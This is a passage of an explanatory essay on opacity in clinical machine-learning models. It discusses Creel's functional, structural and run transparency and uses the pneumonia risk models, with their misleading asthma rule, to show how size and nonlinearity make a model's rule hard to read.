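# Opacity in medical machine learning: the whole model, the code and the single prediction

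## What it means for a clinical prediction model to be opaque

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns data about a patient into an estimate of a diagnosis, a risk or a future event. Some rules fit on a card, such as a score that adds up points for age, blood pressure and smoking. Others are made by machine learning, in which a computer fits the rule to the records of past patients, and the largest contain millions of numbers that no person chose. Hospitals use these models to read scans, spot patients who may be getting worse and help decide who needs treatment. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, report that regulators have approved medical AI systems at a rapidly increasing rate over the past five to ten years, but that clinics are still in the early stages of adopting them.

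A model is opaque when the people who must rely on it, check it or answer for it cannot find out what they need to know about how it works. Transparency is the opposite. People can be ignorant of different things about a model, and for different reasons, so the usual image of a black box, with data going in, a prediction coming out and nothing visible in between, is a little too simple. For example, a hospital's supplier may withhold the formula, or a doctor may have the formula but be unable to read it.

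### How developers train and test a model

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often develops in people in hospital for another reason. Doctors usually recognise it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. By then the damage has begun, so a hospital might want an alert that warns the ward a day or two earlier. Suppose a company builds one.

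The developers start from the records of past admissions. Each record supplies inputs, such as age, blood pressure, drugs and laboratory results, and a label for whether the patient developed kidney injury within the next two days. The developers choose a general form for the rule, with adjustable numbers called parameters. They then run a learning algorithm, which adjusts the parameters until the rule's outputs are as close as possible to the labels. The philosopher Thomas Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes the goal as a function that predicts an outcome Y from inputs X with the least error, where X and Y follow a joint probability distribution D. Nobody can observe D, so the algorithm minimises the average of L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the n patients on file, where f is the rule, θ stands for its parameters, and L is a penalty that grows as the output for patient i gets further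 from that patient's label.

A rule with many parameters can fit the patients on file by picking up their peculiarities, so developers hold some records back and score the finished model on those. A common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose the alert gives risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients who developed kidney injury, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who did not. Of the six pairs of one patient with the injury and one without, the alert orders five correctly and gets one wrong (0.3 against 0.4), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, since only the order counts. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a stated risk of 40% means 40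 patients in 100, or which inputs produced the order.

Records that developers hold back for testing usually come from the same hospitals and years as the training records. External validation is a harder test because it uses patients from other places or times. The concern is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Grote lists some ordinary causes: a hospital may label its data differently, treat a different mix of patients or take its images with different cameras.

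Once installed, the kidney alert reads each patient's record, computes a risk and notifies the ward when the risk passes a set threshold. A doctor then decides whether to repeat the blood test, stop a drug or do nothing.

### Opaque to whom, and for what

The definition of opacity that philosophers cite most often comes from work on computer simulation, as Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2008) called a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) He also defined a stronger notion, essential opacity, in which X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

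On this definition, opacity is a relation between a person and a process, so the same alert can be opaque to a ward doctor and clear to the engineer who built it. Greif attributes this variation to differences in what people already know and in what they want from a system. There is often no common standard for what counts as relevant. Humphreys gave the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to matter.

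Taken literally, the word "all" would make nearly everything opaque to nearly everybody, so the definition depends heavily on "relevant", which Humphreys left largely undefined. Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) defines a relevant element as one that the person can cite to explain an output or another step on the way to it. Which elements qualify depends on the person's job, so no single document would serve everyone. Zednik borrows a list of jobs from Tomsett and colleagues, who had a bank's loan system in mind, but the list also fits the kidney alert fairly well. Whoever enters the data has to know which fields the program reads and in what form. The engineers need to know which parameters or internal patterns to change when the alert goes wrong. A doctor acts on the output, a patient lives with the decision, past patients' records were used to train the model, and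 a regulator has to establish whether the whole system is safe and lawful.

Zednik observes that developers of machine-learning systems can usually read every parameter, yet they are often the first to ask for explanations. This counts against the popular remedy of disclosing the parameters. Publishing all those of the kidney alert would put outsiders in the same position as its developers, who may not understand the model themselves.

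How much a model's opacity matters depends on what the model is used for as well as who uses it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) examines why philosophers doubt that opaque models can support good research while scientists keep reporting breakthroughs with them. The paper attributes this mismatch to philosophers' neglect of how scientists use the models. A chemist who gets a promising molecule from an opaque model can test the molecule. The doctor who receives a kidney warning at three in the morning can order a blood test too, but the warning is about the next day, and no test available that night can show whether it is correct.

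Zednik interprets the impossibility in essential opacity as a practical one, caused by limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce the opacity. Humphreys' later writings are more pessimistic, holding that some models build internal representations that people cannot translate into their own terms. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) replies that scientists keep meaningful control over other components of a machine-learning system, and that control comes in degrees. With the kidney alert, people still choose the records, the labels and the threshold, whether or not they understand the rule the model has learned.

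### The rule, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things we can know about a model: the rule that the whole system follows, how the code implements that rule, and what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion. She calls knowledge of these functional, structural and run transparency, and each has a corresponding kind of opacity.

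Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. For the kidney alert, it would take the form of statements such as "the risk rises with creatinine, and rises faster in patients on certain painkillers", covering every input over its whole range. Creel acknowledges that machine learning complicates this because it involves at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the one it produces. She applies "functional" to both and invites others to subdivide the category. The two are easy to confuse in practice. The company behind the alert could publish its learning algorithm in full even though nobody, inside or outside the company, knew the rule it had produced.

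Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the rule. Programmers can write the same rule in many languages and arrangements, so someone may know the rule but nothing about the code. Before it applies any formula, the alert's program has to fetch the latest creatinine from the laboratory's database, convert the units, decide which earlier value counts as normal for this patient and fill in whatever is missing. Creel's standard requires understanding how the code as written produces the result, which takes more than being able to read it. She uses an example from astronomy to show that skilled people can miss a great deal. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard software packages, compared the answers, and discovered coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed.

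Run transparency is knowledge of one execution of the program, including the hardware and the input data. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. On a hospital ward, a run is more likely to go wrong because the program used yesterday's creatinine result when the newest had not arrived, or because the blood sample came from another patient.

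Creel also includes how the data were produced under this heading. Courts in the United States have used scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and some draw on past arrests. Where the police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the data carry that bias, and a defendant's lawyer could not find it by reading the formula. She stretches the category further with DeepDream, a Google tool that produces pictures of what an image-recognition system associates with a label. Its pictures of dumbbells included arms, probably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this discovery as a gain in run transparency because it revealed a feature of the training data. That fits her definition only if training a model counts as a run in its own right.

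Creel's main claim about the three forms is that they are independent, so a person can have any one of them without the others. She is arguing against an earlier view of Humphreys', that breaking a program into acceptable steps would also yield an understanding of its algorithm. She replies that programs can nearly always be broken into steps, because people write them and machines execute them that way, and that a person can follow every step without understanding what the steps do together. Her best example is a small neural network, a model made of many simple connected units. Given the input and the parameters, an observer can trace every unit's response to a picture and work out which label will result, and still have no idea why the network sorts pictures as it does. With the kidney alert, too, a person could have any one of the three forms without the others.

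| What someone knows | What stays unknown | How it could happen with the kidney alert |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The code and the run | A doctor has read the published formula but has never seen the program that computes it, or its logs |
| The code | The rule and the run | An engineer can trace any calculation in the program but cannot say in general which patients will get a high risk, and has no record of last night |
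| The run | The rule and the code | An investigator has the log of last night's warning, with the creatinine value used and the time it arrived, but neither the formula nor the source code |

The engineer's case is the weakest of the three. If structural transparency requires understanding how the code produces the result, an engineer who cannot state the rule seems to have only part of it. Creel's argument that someone can understand the code without knowing the rule relies on a weaker ability, that of tracing the code's steps. The other two cases hold up well, and they are the ones that should concern a hospital, because a correct, public formula is no evidence that the software applies it correctly or that last night's data were right.

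### Two meanings of "run opacity"

One of the terms in this division changed meaning when Grote brought it into medicine. The change is clearest with LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model around it. In Grote's toy example, a model predicts that a patient in intensive care is at high risk of kidney failure, and LIME returns a list: 25% advanced age, 20% high blood pressure, 15% high creatinine, and so on.

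Creel classes LIME's list as functional transparency, but only partial, because it reveals only the part of the rule used in this one decision. In her view, LIME does not improve structural or run transparency. Grote describes run opacity as not knowing how single instances came about, and he equates the distinction between functional and run opacity with the one computer scientists draw between global and local. According to Hatherley and colleagues, a global explanation concerns the behaviour of a model as a whole, and a local explanation concerns an individual output. On Grote's reading, then, LIME's list reduces run opacity, which Creel denies.

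Run opacity has two meanings, which need separate names. In Creel's sense, the execution sense, it means not knowing what happened when the program ran on particular data, software and hardware. In Grote's sense, the reasons sense, it means not knowing why the model gave this output for this patient.

The difference between local and run opacity matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the laboratory sends a normal creatinine of 80 micromoles per litre to a program that reads the number as milligrams per decilitre, where the same result would be about 0.9. The alert fires for a patient with healthy kidneys. An explanation that lists "high creatinine" first is accurate, since a very high number did drive the output, but it does not expose the mistake. A log of the execution would, provided that someone compared it with the laboratory's own report. When the run is sound, though, a log of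 its thousands of multiplications would not help the doctor understand why the alert fired for this patient and not another. Grote's usage suits the question a clinician asks at the bedside, and Creel's suits the one an investigator asks after an incident. Equating run opacity with local opacity leaves out faults in the data feed or the machine.

Hatherley and colleagues use a rival division that leaves out code and execution. A model has training opacity when experts cannot tell, by inspecting it, how its parameters resulted from its training data. It has inference opacity when they cannot tell why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. Both are subdivisions of what Creel calls functional opacity, and the split adds to her remark about two algorithms. The makers of the kidney alert might understand every line of their learning algorithm and still face training opacity,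 because the final parameters can depend on tiny changes in the records, even in the order in which the algorithm processes them. Greif reports another split, proposed by Florian Boge, between having no insight into how a model operates and having none into what it represents. These finer divisions help with the learned rule, but they are less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its software works, because they don't cover errors such as a faulty unit conversion.

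### Secrecy and lack of training

Creel considers only opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable people. She sets aside two other kinds: a company or government may conceal information, and people may receive information that they cannot understand. Both appear in *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell's study of spam filters, credit scoring and other systems that classify and rank people or messages. Burrell attributes them to deliberate secrecy and technical illiteracy, and lists a third source of opacity, the character of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale at which people apply them.

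Grote brings back the two neglected kinds of opacity, which he calls corporate concealment and data illiteracy. For his own argument, he treats functional and run opacity as the relevant kinds, and he also considers the user's side.

Creel's forms concern what a person does not know about a model, and Burrell's sources concern why the person does not know it, so the two lists combine easily. Suppose the kidney alert is just a weighted sum of six measurements. If the company keeps the weights secret, the hospital does not know the rule, although it is simple enough for any statistician to understand at a glance. Publishing the weights would solve the problem for a statistician, but would hardly help a ward doctor who never learned to read such a formula. If the company instead used a large neural network and published that, even the statistician could not understand it, because of the model's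 size and form.

These situations need different remedies. A contract or a law can end concealment, and teaching or a better display can help the doctor. None of these helps the statistician facing the network, who needs a technical method or a different model. Calling all three situations "the black box problem" makes people more likely to choose the wrong remedy, and the confusion may benefit a supplier that wants to keep a simple formula secret.

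### When opacity gets in the way

Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody has fully explained, and most of them could not say how a CT scanner produces its pictures. Grote asks why an opaque model should be any worse. He takes the pragmatist view that opacity is a problem when it obstructs a purpose, so critics of a model have to say which purpose its opacity obstructs and whose purpose it is. He thinks the two main purposes at stake in clinical medicine are that models keep performing well in new settings and that clinicians who work with them reach sound decisions.

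A model may perform worse in new settings because of distribution shift, or because it fits accidents of its training data and misses what matters medically. An auditor who knows which inputs drive the model might notice this before patients are harmed. Grote connects this to functional opacity, since the auditor needs to know the model's overall rule and not just the reasons behind one output. He argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to perform well in new settings. In principle, developers could train on data so large and varied that new cases would rarely fall outside it, or they could remove every misleading feature from the data beforehand. He doubts that either would succeed alone, because medical datasets are comparatively small, privacy rules restrict sharing, and there are too many misleading features to remove them all. Inspection is therefore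 one safeguard among several. Another is external validation, which can reveal that a model fails at a new hospital even if no one knows why.

It is harder to say what makes a clinician's decision sound. Grote distinguishes cases by how the model's accuracy compares with the clinician's. When a model serves as second reader of a mammogram, the two are about equally accurate, and the radiologist can look at the same image. His example of unequal accuracy is predicting kidney failure from health records, where the model uses so many predictors that a clinician cannot match its accuracy. A doctor who receives a kidney warning therefore has little independent judgement to check it against, and would benefit most from some idea of what produced it. Without that, Grote argues, it is unclear when to override the model, particularly in rare diseases and borderline cases. He adds that junior clinicians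 tend to defer to the output, which may slow their progress towards expertise.

Hatherley and colleagues point out that information about a system's reliability can sometimes help a doctor justify accepting or overriding its output even when the system is opaque, which weakens the case for transparency here. If the hospital knows that the alert performs badly in patients who have just had surgery, the doctor on the surgical ward can discount it without understanding the rule. Some philosophers go further and hold that a model needs only proof of benefit. But average performance, even within a subgroup, does not settle whether the doctor or the alert is right when they disagree about a particular patient, so Grote's worry about overriding still applies.

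The pragmatist test also limits what counts as a solution. Grote asks that any remedy fit clinicians' limited time and mental load, so a faithful account of the alert would fail on a busy ward if it took twenty minutes to read. He also thinks charts and statistical summaries of a model's output are too demanding for patients, although they have a stake in the decision because treatments involve values on which people differ. He would rather they learn in general terms how the model functions, from the clinician or a consent form.

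## Pneumonia risk models: how size and nonlinearity hide a rule

In the 1990s a research group in Pittsburgh built neural networks that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its simpler models. The group decided not to try them on patients because the networks were functionally opaque, meaning that nobody could find out what rule they followed. The group wanted hospitals to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home with antibiotics. Home care is usually more comfortable for patients with mild pneumonia and can be much cheaper. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites an estimate that inpatient care costs 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care.

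### The asthma rule

Much of the work drew on one set of records, from 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of them died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues describe how clinical experts chose 46 items that might be relevant to survival, including age, other diseases, breathing rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to data from 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the remaining 4,352.

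*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the group's datasets, a program that learns if-then rules produced one saying that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. A doctor would expect the opposite, but the pattern in the data was real. Caruana and colleagues explain, plausibly but without giving figures, that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule would send asthma patients home, without the care that had been keeping them alive.

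The researchers could read the asthma rule and delete it, but a neural network contains no such line to delete. They assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. The paper reports no test of this, although someone could have changed only the asthma entry in a patient's record and checked whether the output changed. It lists several possible repairs, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients or without the asthma input, so the group could probably have dealt with asthma. They were more worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might rate them as safe to send home, and nobody would know to look for the mistake.

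The group went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its error was a single negative coefficient, which the researchers could change.

How much accuracy they gave up depends on the data and the measure. On one dataset the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients its lead was only about 0.02. The eight kinds of model were even closer when Cooper and colleagues counted deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive. Over the range they examined, all the models' error rates were within 1% of each other.

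Their network was a standard one, however, and better versions followed. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, trained networks on the same records to rank patients by risk and also to predict laboratory results that arrive only after admission. Among the tenth of patients these networks ranked safest, whom a hospital might consider sending home, 0.74% died, compared with 1.4% for standard networks.

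### Why a good test score did not expose the error

All 14,199 patients were treated in hospital. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned that any model learned from these records assumes that groups of patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home. According to Caruana, this assumption is false for asthma patients.

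The test results could not reveal this. One of the rule-based models labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died, or about 1%, the rate the clinicians had asked for. But these patients were under hospital care, so the rate does not show how many of them would have died at home.

Testing the model on held-back records doesn't reveal the mistake in the asthma rule, because the test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients. Asthma patients in the test set would also have died less often than expected, so a model that used the rule would tend to score better than one that an expert had corrected. The same could happen in external validation if doctors at the second hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care. Finding the mistake therefore requires someone to inspect the rule itself. Caruana (2017) later described to an audience an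 imaginary model, trained on a million patients, with an AUROC of 0.95, and said it wasn't safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first.

Better data would help only in part. Between 1991 and 1994, researchers enrolled 2,287 pneumonia patients at five institutions, including some who were never hospitalized. The 2005 study by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues used these records to compare 11 models, and a neural network again gave the best predictions. The new records filled the gap that Ambrosino and colleagues had pointed out, but doctors had still decided who went home and who went to intensive care, so a good outcome could reflect the treatment rather than the patient's condition. Randomly assigning treatment would separate the two, but as Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to get cleaner data.

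### Three formulas

The logistic regression was easy to correct because of its form. With ten inputs, x₁ to x₁₀, and p for the probability of death, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀x₁₀

The left-hand side is the log odds, called the score here. A score of 0 means a risk of 50%, and a score of −2.2 means about 10%. Each β is a weight that gives the change in the score, for any patient, when its input rises by one. Suppose everything except asthma gives a patient a score of −1.5, or an 18% risk. If the asthma weight is −0.5, having asthma lowers the score to −2.0 and the risk to 12%. An expert can change the weight to +0.5 without having to change anything else in the model, which raises the score to −1.0 and the risk to 27%.

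Straight lines fit many medical measurements badly. A very low body temperature is dangerous and so is a very high one, and no single weight can express both. The researchers of the 1990s got round this by cutting each measurement into ranges that doctors considered meaningful. Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with an additive model, which replaces each straight line with a curve that the algorithm draws from the data:

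log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is the curve for one input. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs and can be drawn as a heat map. The model has 46 inputs and uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole rule fits into 56 graphs. To find a patient's score, a reader looks up the patient's values on each graph and adds the results to a constant.

The table gives the AUROCs that Caruana and colleagues report for this task and for a larger one, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine the outputs of many small models.

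| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison does not include the neural networks of the 1990s. With a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, they would score about 0.86, the same as the additive model, although the older logistic regression may have scored differently. At least on these records, a readable model seems to have lost little or no accuracy.

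The asthma pattern appeared again in the additive model, but an expert could delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the score. In two other suspicious graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because such patients also get earlier or more intensive care. The group had missed both patterns in the 1990s, even though it already had models that people could read, so being able to inspect a rule does not guarantee that anyone will notice what is wrong with it.

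The graph for heart rate revealed a fault in the records. It showed the same risk for all rates between 40 and 120, and when the researchers investigated, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero for heart rate.

A neural network with one hidden layer has a different form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = c + Σₖ vₖ h(bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼxⱼ)

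Each hidden unit k takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, adds an intercept bₖ and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function h. A common choice for h leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, but the pneumonia networks used a smooth curve. The network then takes a weighted sum of the units' outputs. No weight in this second sum belongs to asthma alone, because every hidden unit combines asthma with the other inputs.

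Logistic regression with ten inputs has 11 parameters, ten weights and an intercept. In a network with ten inputs and 20 hidden units, each hidden unit has 11 parameters and the output adds 20 weights and an intercept, so the total is 20 × 11 + 21 = 241. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell's standard network had 30 inputs and eight hidden units, or 8 × 31 + 9 = 257 parameters. Their larger version had 64 hidden units, which gives 2,049 parameters for the ranking of deaths alone. The network in the 1997 comparison had eight hidden units and 63 inputs, because it received some measurements twice (once as a number and once as a range). The same calculation gives 521 parameters, somewhat fewer than the "approximately 600" that Cooper and colleagues report.

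### When one input changes the effect of another

In a weighted sum, a given change in one input changes every patient's score by the same amount. With an interaction, that amount depends on the value of another input. The additive model contains an interaction between age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest were at the highest risk, probably because they had childhood cancers that doctors could not cure, while among patients without cancer the risk rose with age.

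In an invented example, a patient's score is −3 + 1.2a + 2c − 1.5ac, where a is 1 for an older patient and 0 for a younger one, and c is 1 for a patient with cancer and 0 otherwise.

| Patient | Without cancer | With cancer | Effect of cancer on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | −3.0 (risk 4.7%) | −1.0 (risk 26.9%) | +2.0 |
| Older | −1.8 (risk 14.2%) | −1.3 (risk 21.4%) | +0.5 |

Cancer multiplies the odds of death by about 7.4 in the younger patient and by about 1.6 in the older one, so no single number describes how much it raises the risk. A doctor who read only the weight of 2 would badly overestimate the danger to older patients. The interaction is still easy to find, because the formula lists it as a separate term.

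A neural network can compute exactly the same rule without listing the interaction anywhere. Three hidden units are enough: −3 + 1.2h(a) + 2h(c) − 1.5h(a + c − 1), where h turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The third unit, h(a + c − 1), outputs 1 when the patient is older and has cancer, and 0 otherwise. This network has 13 parameters, and someone who knows what to look for can still read it.

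The network with ten inputs and 20 units is much harder to read. For any one patient, some units produce zero, and the rest add up to a weighted sum in which asthma has a fixed weight. For a patient with different test results, other units may produce zero, which gives asthma a different weight and possibly the opposite sign. Each unit divides the space of possible patients along one flat boundary. In ten dimensions, 20 such boundaries can create at most 616,666 regions, each of which can have its own weighted sum. Most would contain no real patient. Even so, changing the asthma entry in one patient's record would show the effect of asthma in that patient's region and perhaps nowhere else, so a thorough check would have to repeat the change across many kinds of patient.

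### Is it the size or the nonlinearity?

Grote writes that the common cause of opacity is a model's complexity, measured by its number of parameters, and that nonlinearity is another cause. One can test each cause by removing it and keeping the other.

First, take the nonlinear function out of the network with 241 parameters, so that every hidden unit simply passes on its weighted sum. The formula becomes

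(c + Σₖ vₖbₖ) + Σⱼ (Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ) xⱼ

The first bracket is one number and the second is one number for each input, so the 241 fitted parameters reduce to ten weights and an intercept, which is a logistic regression. The same would happen with a million hidden units. Suppose asthma enters one unit with a weight of 0.4 and another with a weight of −0.6, and the output multiplies those units by 1 and 2. Asthma's total weight is then 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. The separate weights obscure the asthma rule, but a few lines of algebra recover it.

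A linear model can also be too large for anyone to survey. Reading the weights of a logistic regression with 100,000 of them would take nearly 28 hours at one a second, and the reader would forget most of them. A doctor could still look up the weight for asthma and see that it was negative. But a model with so many inputs would probably spread the influence of asthma over dozens of them, such as inhaler prescriptions, earlier admissions and wheezing, so the asthma weight alone might look harmless.

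A short nonlinear rule, by contrast, is easy to follow. Ambrosino and colleagues print two examples from their program that anyone on the ward could apply. One predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5, and the other predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. Both are nonlinear because the prediction jumps at a threshold, and in the first the effect of age also depends on the oxygen reading.

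In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton distinguishes between simulatable and decomposable models. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations makes sense on its own. A logistic regression with ten inputs is both. One with 100,000 weights is not simulatable, but it is still decomposable if its inputs have clear meanings.

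The larger additive model of Caruana and colleagues is in much the same position. They fitted it to 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each, and it has 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they examined only the six terms that added most to the risk. One patient had made 40 inpatient visits, 19 of them in the past year, and the model gave a 93% chance of readmission. Each term is a graph that a doctor can read, so individual predictions are easy to follow. But a misleading term like the one for asthma could go unnoticed among thousands of others until someone happened to examine the prediction for a patient it affected.

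The models of the 1990s all used the same patients, so they are a good test of whether the number of parameters determines how readable a model is. The smallest logistic regression had ten parameters and the network about 600. The rule sets had between 192 and 1,040, counting every condition in every rule, so some were larger than the network. Yet the group considered the rules readable and the network unreadable. The difference was decomposability, since a reader can understand a rule about asthma by itself, unlike a weight inside the network. But the rules were less independent than they look. When several applied to one patient and disagreed, the program added up their strengths, so deleting the asthma rule could change a total to which many other rules contributed.

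The method with the most parameters is nearest neighbours, which keeps all the training records. To assess a new patient, the program finds the 400 most similar past patients and reports what share of them died. Cooper and colleagues count 620,362 parameters, made up of 63 values for each of the 9,847 training patients, plus the number 400. Despite the large parameter count, a person can learn the procedure in a minute, and a doctor could look through the 400 records behind a prediction. It would still be hard to say in general which patients get a high predicted risk, or whether asthma lowers it.

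As these small networks show, a network can be opaque with far fewer than a billion parameters. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues were already calling it difficult to inspect a trained network and see what it had learned, and theirs had about 600 weights. Grote writes that deep learning models consist of billions of parameters, and that this explains why it is difficult to infer how they reach a prediction. The figure is a common exaggeration. Large language models do have billions, but many other deep networks have between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions. Images push the number up. By the counting formula, connecting the 50,176 inputs from a 224 by 224 greyscale picture to 100 hidden units and one output takes about five million parameters. Networks designed for images usually need fewer because they use the same weights in many parts of the picture.

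### Five suspected causes

Size and nonlinearity are two of five properties that writers have blamed for the opacity of deep networks. The others are continuity, instrumentality and incrementality. A network is continuous because it works with quantities that vary smoothly, whereas a rule would use categories such as "high" and "low". It is instrumental because it relies on internal quantities that nobody has given a meaning. It is incremental because training adjusts its parameters after each small batch of records, and the batches come in a particular order.

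One philosophical argument tests whether these properties make a model opaque by adding them one at a time to a small model that people agree is transparent, such as a short decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions). It also distinguishes inference opacity (why a model gives its outputs) from training opacity (how its parameters came from the data), as Hatherley and colleagues do.

| Property | Enough to cause inference opacity? | Enough to cause training opacity? |
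|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order of the records makes no difference |

Several of these verdicts are convincing. Nobody can follow a decision tree with a million questions, so size can cause inference opacity, but it need not cause training opacity. The pneumonia group also built a simple Bayesian model that combines 136 probabilities, each a proportion that a clerk could count in the records, such as the share of patients with cancer among those who died. Counting a million such proportions would take longer, but the process would be no harder to understand. The same model shows that continuity need not cause opacity, since it works with probabilities throughout and is still easy to understand when small. Nonlinearity need not cause opacity either, since a short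 decision tree is nonlinear and easy to follow.

The case for incrementality is also fairly strong. A network with just two parameters could have gone through its training records thousands of times, and its final values might depend on an order that nobody kept. How it got those values doesn't affect what it does with them. An untrained network could start with the same two values by chance, and its predictions would be equally easy or hard to understand. The table makes an exception because some methods that learn from one record at a time are guaranteed to produce the same decision tree whatever the order.

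The asthma patients in the training data had received more intensive care, and no record of the training process would have contained this crucial fact. This kind of training opacity therefore posed little danger to the pneumonia patients, and knowing the order in which the network processed its records would not have helped.

The verdict on instrumentality is more doubtful. The argument for it is that science often uses compound quantities such as mass, which is volume times density. A small model that uses mass as an input is clear, so a hidden unit that combines two inputs should be no less clear. But physicists know what mass is and can measure it in other ways, while a hidden unit in the pneumonia network mixed 63 inputs in proportions that matched nothing doctors had a name for. The reply is that the difficulty then comes from the number of inputs, and so from size.

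It answers objections about nonlinearity in the same way, arguing that two or three nonlinear steps are easy to follow, so if a hundred are not, the number of steps is the cause. This proves less than it seems to, because a hundred linear steps collapse into one, however many parameters they contain. Size makes a network hard to read only when something prevents its parts from merging into a simpler rule, as the nonlinear function did in the pneumonia network. Adding properties to small models one at a time can show which ones cause opacity on their own, but it is poorly suited to detecting causes that work together.

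The argument includes a reply to the objection that deep networks have all these properties at once. The reply is the admittedly unproven hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. Whether the pneumonia network refutes this hypothesis depends on whether 600 parameters counts as small. That is tiny by today's standards, but it is far more than anyone can hold in mind.

There is also disagreement about which models are transparent. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, serve in the argument as an example of models that people often consider transparent, but Caruana and colleagues list them with neural networks as unintelligible. The two sides would probably disagree less about specific forests, such as one of three short trees or one of 500 deep trees. The examples support the view that size can be enough for inference opacity, if size means the length of the shortest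 accurate description of the rule, but not the stronger view that the number of parameters determines whether a model is opaque in this way.

### The medical knowledge that was missing

Grote also lists the lack of explicitly built-in medical knowledge as a cause of opacity, but this lack does not by itself make a model opaque. It does explain why the models learned the asthma rule, since any doctor could have pointed out that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. Logistic regression lacked the same knowledge and made the same mistake, yet the mistake was easy to see in that model.

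How easily people can correct a model depends a great deal on its form. Cooper and colleagues list as a weakness of neural networks that they are difficult to modify to include medical expertise missing from the training data. With the additive model, an expert can add this knowledge after training by redrawing a graph. Missing knowledge can also make a network harder to read. If the pneumonia network had first estimated something familiar, such as how badly the lungs were failing, and then used that estimate to predict death, a doctor could have checked the estimate against the patient's condition.

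Building medical knowledge into a model can also make it perform worse. Doctors had used their knowledge to divide age and the other measurements into ranges, and when Caruana and colleagues gave their additive model those ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUROC fell by about 0.01. With the original numbers, the model's curve for age had picked up details that the ranges missed, including a small jump in risk at 67. The researchers suggest that retirement might explain the jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, but they cannot rule out an accident of the data.

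Medical experts had chosen the 46 inputs to all these models, and each input had a familiar name, so a doctor who had never seen the models could still think to ask about asthma. An image-reading network receives only the brightness of thousands of pixels, with no list of findings to check. Some detectors of Covid-19 in chest X-rays turned out to rely on text markers and the edges of the image.

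## Covid-19 detectors for chest X-rays: high accuracy for the wrong reasons

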